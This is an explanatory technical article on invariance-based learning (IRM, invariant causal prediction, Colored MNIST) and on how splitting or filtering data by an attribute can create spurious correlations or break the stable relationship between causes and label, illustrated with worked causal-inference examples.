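# How splitting or selecting data by an attribute can create spurious correlations and hide stable relationships

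## Environments, stable relationships and the warning about splitting data

A machine learning model predicts a label Y from features X. In image recognition, the features are the pixels and the label is the name of what the picture shows. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the labelled examples and adjusts the model until its average error on them is small. The model learns whatever associations between features and label lower this error, including those that exist only because of how the data was collected. Such an association is called a spurious correlation, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in new conditions.

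One family of methods compares data gathered under different conditions to try to separate spurious correlations from lasting ones. A symptom that predicts a disease equally well in five hospitals is more likely to predict it well in a sixth than a symptom whose usefulness varies between hospitals. These methods need data divided into groups, but many datasets aren't. Splitting a dataset by an attribute such as date or place produces groups, but it is also a form of selection, so it can create correlations that weren't there before and break the relationship the method is meant to find. Whether it does so depends on what causes what, so most of the vocabulary comes from causal inference.

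### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Someone labels a large set of photographs to train a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network can reach a low error with a simple rule that classifies green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

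The cow example has a real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

The same paper also measured how much worse a classifier does at new locations, using 57,868 images from motion-triggered cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at ten of the sites misidentified the animal in 19% of test pictures from those sites and in 41% of pictures from nine new sites with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to about 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. The scenery around the animal is therefore probably not the whole explanation,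 since lighting and camera position also differ between sites.

### Environments and the worst case

Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping data from different environments separate. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background, and 90% of those from another country. The link between green and cow is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, while the shape of a cow presumably stays the same. Pooling the pictures hides this difference, which is the clue that the link with green is unstable.

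Researchers routinely pool and shuffle their data. MNIST, the best-known handwritten digit dataset, derives from an older collection called NIST, which gathered digits from different writers under different conditions. MNIST's creators shuffled this material so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also discarded evidence about what stays the same from one writer to another.

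The goal of all this is low error in environments that nobody has sampled yet. Write $R^e(f)$ for the average error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The out-of-distribution risk is then

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

the error in the worst environment of a large set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, of which the training environments are a small part. The set needs limits. An environment where everybody has agreed to call cows camels would defeat any predictor.

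The limits come from a structural equation model, which is a list of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects turns the list into a graph, which must contain no loops. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following the arrows forwards.

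Each intervention replaces one or more of the equations and produces an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if the graph still has no loops, the expected value of the label Y given its parents (its direct causes) is unchanged, and the variance of Y around that value stays within a finite range. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that a valid intervention can produce. The stable relationship, which holds across all of these environments, is the distribution of Y given its parents or, in this slightly looser version, the mean of that distribution.

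### Three regressions

The smallest useful case has three variables. Arjovsky and colleagues call it Example 1:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1).$$

$X_1$ causes Y, and Y causes $X_2$. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression can predict Y from $X_1$, $X_2$, or both. The formulas in the table come from the paper, and the last column adds a new environment in which $\sigma^2$ is small.

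| Features used | Coefficient | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ | $\sigma^2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\frac{1}{2})$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.167 |
| Both: weight on $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.909 |
| Both: weight on $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.091 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps its coefficient across environments. The other coefficients change so little between the two training environments that one could easily attribute the difference to noise, but they are badly wrong in the new environment.

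ERM still favors $X_2$ because it lowers the training error. In the training environments, the regression on both features has a mean squared error just under 1, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on $X_1$ alone. This advantage lasts only while the equation for $X_2$ stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a valid intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million. A predictor with a weight of 0.9 on $X_2$ then misses by about 900,000, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$, with coefficient 1, is unaffected. It is the only predictor in the example with finite out-of-distribution risk.

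A rule can be stable and still predict poorly. Among rules that ignore the features, always predicting zero is optimal in every environment, but its squared error is twice that of the rule based on $X_1$. So a method has to select for both predictive power and stability.

Two familiar remedies fail to isolate the stable relationship. One is to minimise the error of the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and any such weighting leaves a large coefficient on $X_2$. The other, common in domain adaptation, is to look for features whose own distribution is the same in every environment. In Example 1 that would exclude $X_1$, since its variance changes from 10 to 20.

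### Invariant risk minimisation

The alternative proposed in 2019, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns a representation $\Phi$ of the features together with a classifier $w$ that works on top of it. It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

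For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that examples with the same value of $\Phi(X)$ must have the same average label in each environment. Green backgrounds fail this test if images with green backgrounds show cows more often in one country than in the other.

The constraint is hard to compute with, because each environment has an optimisation problem of its own inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

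$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero in an environment when scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. In Example 1, the predictor $0.952\,X_2$ is the best rule based on $X_2$ when $\sigma^2$ is 10, so its gradient is zero in that environment. When $\sigma^2$ is 20, the output should be slightly larger, and the squared gradient is about 3.3. The predictor $X_1$ has a gradient of zero in both environments.

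The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy, and when $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ERM. Dropping $X_2$ raises the training error so much that $\lambda$ may have to be very large. In the short program that Arjovsky and colleagues print for this example, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the error.

It is less clear whether IRMv1 works well on harder problems. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), who include three of the four inventors of IRM, found that IRMv1 came close to the best achievable error only on a problem modelled on Example 1. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) still describe its practical effectiveness as heavily debated.

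### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older statistical procedure for finding the causes of a variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) presented it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. ICP applies to features that mean something individually, such as the activity of a gene, where one can list the candidate causes.

1. For each set S of features, test the hypothesis that Y depends on the features in S in the same way in all environments. In the linear version this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of the residuals.
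2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that all the kept sets have in common.

The intersection in the last step looks wasteful, and a variant of Example 1 shows what it is for. Fix the variance of the noise in Y at 1, and let only the variance of $X_1$ change, from 10 to 20. The empty set fails the test, because Y varies more in the second environment. $X_2$ alone fails too; its coefficient goes from 0.917 to 0.955. $X_1$ alone passes, as it should. But the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$ also passes, with a coefficient of one half on each feature in both environments, because nothing has disturbed the step from Y to $X_2$. The two surviving sets share $X_1$, and ICP returns $X_1$. (IRM would go wrong here. Using both features is optimal in each environment and halves the error, so the constraint does nothing to exclude $X_2$.)

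Intersecting also gives ICP its guarantee. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% it does not reject the set of true direct causes. In that case the output contains only direct causes, though it may well omit some or all of them.

Peters and colleagues illustrate a single test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C clearly varies more under the interventions than in the undisturbed observations, so they can reject the empty set. Once they condition on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data is no longer significant. YPL273W is then a plausible cause of YMR321C, but ICP reports it as a cause only if every other set that is not rejected also contains it.

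ICP requires more stability than IRM does, because the whole distribution of the noise in Y must be the same in every environment. In the original Example 1, that noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects every set of variables, including the correct one, and selects no variables.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of MNIST to which they added colour as a known spurious feature. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip the label at random in 25% of cases, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time. Finally, they colour each image red or green to match its final label, but use the opposite colour in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment they use the opposite colour in 90% of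 cases, so the colour that went with a label in training nearly always goes with the other label.

The causal order is the same as in Example 1: the digit determines the label, up to noise, and the label determines the colour. The rule from digit to label is the same in every environment, and only the rule from label to colour changes. On the training data, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, and is right in 85% of cases if the two environments are equally large. The average accuracies below come from training small neural networks ten times with each method.

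| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only colour would score 10% in the test environment, so the ERM network, at 17.1%, relied mostly on colour and only a little on the digit. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but nearly 50 points higher on the test. IRM didn't completely remove the effect of colour, since a network trained on grey images scored about six points higher on the test. IRM's results also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.4 for the grey-image network. Researchers still use the recipe, and *GRIT* (2025) follows it with the same three percentages.

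This is a favourable test of IRM, with one spurious feature, two environments built to reveal it, and a stable relationship that holds exactly. The relationship holds exactly because Arjovsky and colleagues made the environments by changing the rule that assigns colours, rather than by sorting a finished set of coloured digits into two groups, as a practitioner with one dataset would have to do.

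### What happens when there is only one dataset

They discuss that situation briefly in the paper's theoretical part (Section 4.1), where they ask when stability across the training environments implies stability across all environments. They prove that it does for linear models if there are enough environments, and if those environments differ enough from one another and share an underlying stable relationship. Before stating the theorem, they consider two ways of creating environments from a large dataset and find problems with both.

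Random subsets of a dataset follow the same distribution, so using them as environments provides no diversity to learn from. For example, pooling the two training environments of Colored MNIST and splitting the result into random halves gives two sets in which colour disagrees with the label in about 15% of cases. A predictor based on colour is then equally good in both, so IRM does not reject it and gives the same result as ERM. On the same halves, ICP normally accepts the empty set and reports no causes.

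The other way is to condition on some variable, which means grouping examples into environments by its value. This can make the environments as diverse as one wants, but according to Arjovsky and colleagues, conditioning on arbitrary variables "may introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest". In an extreme case, sorting the cow and camel pictures by label puts all the cows in one environment and all the camels in the other. The two environments are very different, but they are useless because the label is constant within each one, so no feature helps predict it, not even the animal's shape.

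Less extreme choices are harder to judge. For example, in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) looked for the causes of national fertility rates. They used United Nations data on nine candidate causes, including infant mortality, GDP per head and the share of people living in cities, and took the continent as the environment. This required assuming that a country's continent affects its fertility rate only through the other variables. They say that the choice is debatable.

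The theorem is much more precise about diversity than about its other requirement. With $d$ features and a representation of rank $r$, it requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, which means more than 7 for ten features and rank five. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, since two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the environments differ by a number $\gamma$ and finds that, for one type of shift, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed.

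The theorem assumes the stable relationship. In every environment, the label must be a fixed linear function of certain hidden variables plus noise that is independent of those variables. Splitting the data by an attribute can break this independence, because selecting examples by something the label affects can make the noise and the hidden variables dependent within each group. The theorem provides no way to tell whether a given attribute does this.

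Arjovsky and colleagues cite Section 3.3 of Peters and colleagues for the warning, but that section explains when splitting is safe. Roughly, the guarantee of ICP still holds when the split uses a variable that Y does not affect, though Peters and colleagues leave open how many of the causes such a split would reveal. Section 3.3 gives no example or derivation for splits that use a variable Y does affect. Peters and colleagues come closest to prohibiting these in half a sentence of Section 5, which rules out splits that depend on Y, its descendants or hidden variables. Neither passage works out what harm such splits would do.

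## How conditioning on an attribute changes the link between features and label

We can work out the harm using only Bayes' rule. The calculation is the same for splitting a dataset as for filtering it, but filtering is easier to start with.

### The selection identity

Suppose somebody goes through a dataset, keeps some of the examples and drops the rest. Write $S=1$ for the examples they keep. The chance of keeping an example may depend in any way on its features $x$ and its label $y$. Among all examples with features $x$, a fraction $P(y \mid x)\,P(S=1 \mid y, x)$ have the label $y$ and also stay in the data. Dividing by the fraction that stay in the data whatever their label gives the new distribution of the label:

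$$P(y \mid x, S=1) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(S=1 \mid y, x)}{P(S=1 \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the average of $P(S=1 \mid y, x)$ over the labels that occur at $x$. Selection makes a label more common at that $x$ if its chance of being selected is above this average, and rarer if it is below.

Suppose half of the patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease, and a hospital has records for 90% of those with the disease and 30% of those without it. In the records, the share with the disease is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. When the label has only two values, the calculation is simpler with odds, because selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two selection rates. Here the ratio is 90%/30%, or 3, so the odds of disease rise from 1:1 to 3:1.

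The fraction in the identity equals one for every label exactly when $P(S=1 \mid y, x)$ is the same for all the labels that occur at $x$. Let $x$ stand for the direct causes of Y, so that $P(y \mid x)$ is the stable relationship. Selection leaves this relationship unchanged exactly when Y and S are independent given X, meaning that the chance of keeping an example does not depend on the label once the direct causes are known. The chance may still depend strongly on $x$. If age is the only cause of a disease, keeping 1% of the young patients and all of the old ones greatly changes the mix of ages but leaves the risk at any given age the same.

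A split is the same operation, done once for each value of the split attribute U. Environment $u$ is what remains after dropping every example with a different value, so $U=u$ takes the place of $S=1$:

$$P(y \mid x, U=u) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(U=u \mid y, x)}{P(U=u \mid x)}.$$

The split is valid if the fraction equals one for every $u$, which means that Y and U are independent given the direct causes. A valid split stays valid when values of U are merged, for example by grouping years into decades, because if U carries no information about Y given $x$, no function of U does either.

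Unlike filtering, splitting loses nothing. Averaging the environments, each weighted by its share of the examples at $x$, gives back the original relationship:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(U=u \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, U=u).$$

If an invalid split makes a label more common in one environment, the label must be rarer in another. With two environments, its share shifts more in the smaller one. In the hospital example, 60% of the patients with those symptoms have a record, and 75% of that group have the disease. Among the 40% without a record, 12.5% have it. Splitting these patients by whether they have a record therefore gives the wrong risk in both environments, although the pooled data give the correct risk of 50%.

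IRM requires slightly less than this because it compares only averages. For example, we can split Example 1 by whether Y lies within one unit of $X_1$. This split uses Y directly, but because the noise is symmetric, the mean of Y given $X_1$ is still $X_1$ in both groups, and only the spread of Y changes.

### Colliders

Selecting on the label distorts the label, and selection can also make two unrelated variables correlated.

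Let Y and Z be two independent fair coins, each recorded as 0 or 1, and keep the cases in which at least one of them is 1. Four combinations were equally common and three of them remain. Among the remaining cases with Z = 1, Y is 1 half of the time, as before. Among those with Z = 0, Y is always 1, because a pair of zeros does not qualify. So

$$P(Y=1 \mid Z=1, S=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid Z=0, S=1) = 1.$$

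The two coins now have a correlation of −1/2. The selection identity gives the same answer with Z in place of $x$. When Z = 0, the chance of keeping a case is 1 if Y = 1 and 0 if Y = 0, which averages to 1/2. Selection therefore doubles the probability that Y = 1, from 1/2 to 1.

Ear and throat infections are a medical version of the two coins in *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*. The two infections may be unrelated in the population. But a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely than other people to have a throat infection, since something must have brought them to the clinic.

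This is Berkson's paradox, named after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He pointed out that two diseases that are independent in the general population can look associated in studies of hospital patients, as Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014) recount in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*. The modern account uses causal graphs. A variable that two others affect is called a collider, because the two arrows collide there, as in $Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$. Conditioning on the collider can make its two causes dependent. Griffith and colleagues (2020) apply this to data collection in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. If a risk factor and an outcome both affect who ends up in the sample, then analyzing only that sample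 means conditioning on a collider.

Conditioning on a variable downstream of the collider is enough to produce the effect, as Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. For the coins, suppose an assistant records whether at least one coin shows 1 and gets it wrong 10% of the time. Among the cases recorded as having at least one 1, $P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)$ is 0.9 instead of 1, while $P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)$ is still 1/2, so the errors weaken the association but don't remove it.

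Some selections that depend on both variables create no association at all. Gkatzionis and colleagues write the chance of selection as

$$\log P(S=1 \mid X, Y) = \delta_0 + \delta_1 X + \delta_2 Y + \delta_3 XY$$

and prove that, for a label with two values, selection changes the coefficient of X in a logistic regression by exactly $\delta_3$. If $\delta_3$ is zero, the chance is a product of one factor that depends on X and another that depends on Y, and the coefficient stays as it was.

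This exception is much less useful for splitting than for filtering, because a split also keeps the examples that a filter would discard. Suppose a case goes into the first environment with probability 0.8 if Y = 1 and 0.4 if Y = 0, and that Z = 0 halves both probabilities. In that environment the coins remain independent, with Y = 1 twice as common as Y = 0 at either value of Z. In the second environment, $P(Y=1)$ is 0.25 when Z = 1 and about 0.43 when Z = 0, so the coins are no longer independent. In general, if the probability of the first environment is a product $a(z)\,b(y)$, the probability of the second is $1 - a(z)\,b(y)$. For two binary variables, that is also a product only if $a$ or $b$ is constant. So if both coins affect the attribute, a two-way split always links them in at least one environment.

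The most extreme example is to split on whether the two coins agree. Z then predicts Y perfectly in both environments, but in opposite directions, and Z and Y are not associated in the pooled data.

### Reading the condition off a graph

People often know roughly what causes what without knowing any of the probabilities. D-separation is a rule for deciding from the graph alone whether two variables must be independent. It considers every path between them, where a path may follow arrows forwards or backwards. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path in either of two ways:

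- The set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

If the set blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given the set in any data that a model with this graph can produce.

Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, give a theorem that one can recover $P(y \mid x)$ from selected data if and only if X d-separates Y from S. A graph in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) shows a case where selection is harmless because X affects both Y and S, and conditioning on X blocks the only path between them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic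 fairness*, apply the same test to predictors. The best possible predictor for the selected data is also the best for the full population if its inputs d-separate Y from S.

The "if" in the theorem follows directly from the selection identity. The "only then" is less obvious, and it concerns what the graph can guarantee. When the coins are split by agreement, Y affects U and nothing blocks the arrow between them, yet $P(Y=1)$ is still 1/2 in both environments because Z is fair. If Z equals 1 in 60% of cases, $P(Y=1)$ is 0.6 where the coins agree and 0.4 where they don't. Somebody who knows only the graph cannot rule this out. Further assumptions can sometimes help, and for a model of women's labour supply, Hünermund and Bareinboim conclude that only stronger assumptions about functional form would be enough.

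### Splitting on something the label does not affect

The safety condition in Section 3.3 of Peters and colleagues is easier to apply, since it requires knowing only whether Y affects the split attribute. Let U be a variable other than Y that is not a descendant of Y, let $h$ be any function of U, and let $X_{S^*}$ be the direct causes of Y. Their equation 18 is

$$Y \mid X_{S^*} \;\overset{d}{=}\; Y \mid X_{S^*},\, h(U) = z$$

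for every value $z$ that $h$ can take. The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Given its direct causes, the label has the same distribution in every environment, so the split is valid.

Peters and colleagues derive this from the local Markov property, which holds in any structural equation model without loops and with independent noise. Under this property, a variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents. So given its direct causes, Y is independent of U and therefore of $h(U)$, as stated in equation 18.

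They cite the property and don't prove it. The proof for Y is short, though, and it reveals where the assumptions come in.

1. The model gives $Y = f(X_{S^*}, N)$, where N is the noise in Y and is independent of all the other noise terms.
2. Trace U back to its parents, then to their parents, and so on. The trail never reaches Y, since U would otherwise be a descendant of Y. So U is a function of noise terms other than N. The same is true of the direct causes of Y, because the graph has no loops.
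3. N is therefore independent of U and the direct causes taken together.
4. Fix the direct causes at $x$. The label is then $f(x, N)$, and learning the value of U does not change the distribution of N. So it does not change the distribution of the label either.

In the selection identity, this means that $P(U=u \mid y, x)$ equals $P(U=u \mid x)$, so the fraction is one. The argument also works for several attributes, provided that Y affects none of them. U may be one of the direct causes, although Peters and colleagues expect ICP to have more power if it isn't. For instance, one can split the data in Example 1 by whether $X_1$ is positive. Cases with $X_1 = 2$ then occur in only one of the two environments, but their mean Y is still 2.

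If U precedes Y, it cannot be an effect of Y. This is the easiest evidence that U is not a descendant of Y, and it is the example Peters and colleagues give. For instance, a patient's year of birth cannot be an effect of this year's diagnosis.

### Hidden causes

The guarantee requires $X_{S^*}$ to contain all the direct causes of Y, and real datasets rarely record them all. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find every direct cause in certain linear models. These models also assume that all variables are observed (Section 4.1), though the paper explains how to weaken this assumption.

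A small model shows what can go wrong. Let

$$Y = X_1 + H + N,$$

where $X_1$, $H$ and $N$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody has recorded H. In the whole dataset, the mean of Y given $X_1$ is $X_1$. Suppose that the dataset contains an attribute U that is a copy of H, and that somebody splits on whether U is positive. Y does not affect U, so U appears to meet the condition. But H averages 0.798 in one half of the data and −0.798 in the other. The mean of Y given $X_1$ is therefore $X_1 + 0.798$ in one environment and $X_1 - 0.798$ in the other.

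Equation 18 still holds in this model. Given both $X_1$ and H, the attribute U adds no information about Y. But H is unrecorded, so we can't condition on it, and given $X_1$ alone, U is highly informative about Y. The same thing happens if U is a direct cause of Y that is missing from the features. If doctors loosen the criteria for a diagnosis one year, the date affects the label directly, and splitting by date changes the relationship between symptoms and diagnosis.

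Splitting on U shifts the mean of Y even if U and Y only share the hidden cause H. For example, if U is H plus independent noise of variance 1, splitting on the sign of U shifts the mean of Y by 0.564 in each direction. More noise makes the shift smaller, but no finite amount eliminates it.

Pfohl and colleagues call this pattern outcome shift when the groups are parts of a population, such as racial or ethnic groups. They attribute it to an unobserved variable that affects the outcome and has a different distribution in each group, rather than to a direct effect of group membership. As a result, $P(Y \mid X)$ also differs between groups. Of the six basic graphs they consider for differences between groups, only covariate shift implies that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every group. Splitting the data by continent, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues do in their fertility study, carries the same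 risk, since the recorded variables may leave out something that differs between continents and affects fertility.

A hidden cause can do damage even if it is unrelated to the split attribute. Let U be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$X_1 = U + H + V, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + N,$$

where $H$, $V$ and $N$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. U and H are independent, and U affects Y only through $X_1$. But $X_1$ is a collider of U and H, and anyone who predicts Y from $X_1$ is conditioning on it. If $X_1$ is 0 in the environment where U adds 1, the rest of $X_1$ must sum to −1, so H is probably low. The mean of Y works out as $\frac{3}{2}X_1 - \frac{1}{2}U$. At $X_1 = 0$ that is −0.5 in one environment and +0.5 in the other.

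Peters and colleagues (Section 5) address this case with what economists call an instrumental variable. They require the remainder $Y - X\gamma$ to have the same distribution in every environment, but no longer require it to be independent of the features. In the model above, the remainder at the true coefficient $\gamma = 1$ is $H + N$, whose distribution doesn't depend on U. ICP's guarantee then still holds, as long as the split does not depend on H, Y or the descendants of Y. However, testing each set of features becomes much harder computationally, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficient (here it would give a slope of 1.5 within each environment).

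Earlier selection of the data can also break the safety condition. Suppose Y and U are independent fair coin flips, U precedes Y, and no hidden variable affects either of them, but the data collector recorded a case only if at least one of them was 1. Splitting this dataset on U gives one environment (U = 1) in which Y is 1 half of the time and another (U = 0) in which Y is always 1. The proof fails because it assumes that the data follow the structural equation model, whereas these data are a filtered sample from it. Knowing that U came before Y therefore rules out Y affecting U, but does not by itself make the split valid.

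### Splitting Example 1 on an effect of the label

The danger that timing rules out can be large. In Example 1 from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes Y and Y causes $X_2$. We can illustrate this danger by setting all the noise variances to 1 and splitting the data on whether $X_2$ is positive.

For a fixed $X_1 = x$, the value of $X_2$ is $x + N_Y + N_2$, where $N_Y$ is the noise in Y and $N_2$ the noise in $X_2$. A case belongs to the positive group if $N_Y + N_2 > -x$. The sum of the two noise terms has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and since the terms have equal variance, $N_Y$ contributes half of the sum on average. With $\varphi$ for the density of a standard Gaussian variable and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution, this gives

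$$E[Y \mid X_1 = x, X_2 > 0] = x + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\frac{\varphi(x/\sqrt{2})}{\Phi(x/\sqrt{2})},$$

$$E[Y \mid X_1 = x, X_2 \le 0] = x - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\frac{\varphi(x/\sqrt{2})}{\Phi(-x/\sqrt{2})}.$$

Some values are:

| $X_1$ | Share with $X_2 > 0$ | Mean of Y, all data | Mean of Y, $X_2 > 0$ | Mean of Y, $X_2 \le 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7.9% | −2 | −0.681 | −2.113 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.564 | −0.564 |
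| 1 | 76.0% | 1 | 1.289 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 2 | 2.113 | 0.681 |

At $X_1 = 0$, the mean of Y differs between the two groups by more than one standard deviation of the noise in Y. At $X_1 = 2$, the positive group contains 92% of the cases, so its mean is close to the overall mean. The other group's mean is 1.32 below the overall mean, because a case with $X_1 = 2$ only gets into that group if the two noise terms sum to −2 or less, which typically requires an unusually low $N_Y$.

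This is Berkson's paradox again, with $X_1$ and the noise $N_Y$ in place of the two coins. They are independent in the whole dataset and both affect Y, so Y is a collider. $X_2$ is a descendant of Y. Within each group, $X_1$ and $N_Y$ have a correlation of about −0.27, but the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that this correlation is zero in every environment.

Comparing regressions between the groups would reveal only part of the problem. A straight line fitted to Y and $X_1$ has an intercept of 0.585 in the positive group and −0.585 in the other, but the slope is 0.731 in both because reversing the sign of every variable swaps the groups. The true slope is 1, so comparing only the slopes would show that the groups agree, but not that both estimates are wrong.

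The split does more harm the more closely $X_2$ follows Y. If the noise in $X_2$ has variance $\tau^2$, the shift at $X_1 = 0$ is $0.798/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. Splitting on Y itself ($\tau^2 = 0$) gives a shift of 0.798. A variance of 9 reduces it to 0.25, and a variance of 99 reduces it to 0.08, which would be hard to notice in a small sample. A split on a remote effect of the label is probably a minor problem in practice, even though Peters and colleagues' condition doesn't cover it.

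### Two different harms

Arjovsky and colleagues warn of two dangers, a new spurious correlation and a broken stable relationship. Each can occur without the other, as one small dataset shows. Let $X_1$ and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y equal $X_1$ with probability 0.75. $X_1$ is the only cause of Y, and Z is an irrelevant feature. In the table, each row after the first describes one environment that a split could produce.

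| Environment | $P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}1)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}0)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ or Z is 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A copy of Y, 80% accurate, is 1 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y or Z is 1 | 0.857 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y equals Z | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

By equation 18, conditioning on "$X_1$ or Z is 1" does not change the stable relationship between $X_1$ and Y, because Y affects neither $X_1$ nor Z. But Z now helps predict Y, because if Z is 0, $X_1$ must be 1, and Y is probably 1 too. A model that can detect $X_1$ perfectly gains nothing from Z. This correlation matters when the true cause is hard to detect and the irrelevant feature is easy to detect, as with the shape of a cow and the colour of the grass.

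By contrast, conditioning on the inaccurate copy of the label leaves Z useless but changes the relationship between $X_1$ and Y a lot: at $X_1 = 0$, the more common label is now 1 instead of 0. The odds of Y = 1 are four times higher at both values of $X_1$, so the ratio between the odds at $X_1 = 1$ and at $X_1 = 0$ is still nine. Gkatzionis and colleagues derive the corresponding result for linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under their model of selection, the intercept moves by $\delta_2\sigma^2$ and the slope by $\delta_3\sigma^2$, so selection without interaction shifts the line without changing its slope.

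That result requires the log of the selection probability to be linear in Y. The split on $X_2 > 0$ in Example 1 doesn't meet this requirement. The probability of landing in the positive group depends only on Y once Y is known, with no interaction, yet the slope still falls from 1 to 0.731.

Conditioning on "Y or Z is 1" creates a spurious correlation between the label Y and the irrelevant feature Z and hides the stable relationship. Conditioning on "Y equals Z" makes Z a perfect predictor of Y. It leaves the stable relationship unchanged if Z is a fair coin, even though the label affects the split attribute.

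A split that creates a new spurious correlation can still be useful. Suppose one environment contains the cases in which $X_1$ equals Z, and the other contains the rest. The split is valid, since Y affects neither $X_1$ nor Z. Among cases with Z = 1, Y is 1 in 75% of those in the first environment and 25% of those in the second. The split has created a strong association between Z and the label in each environment, but the association reverses between them, so a method that compares the two environments can reject Z.

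## What invariance methods learn from good and bad splits

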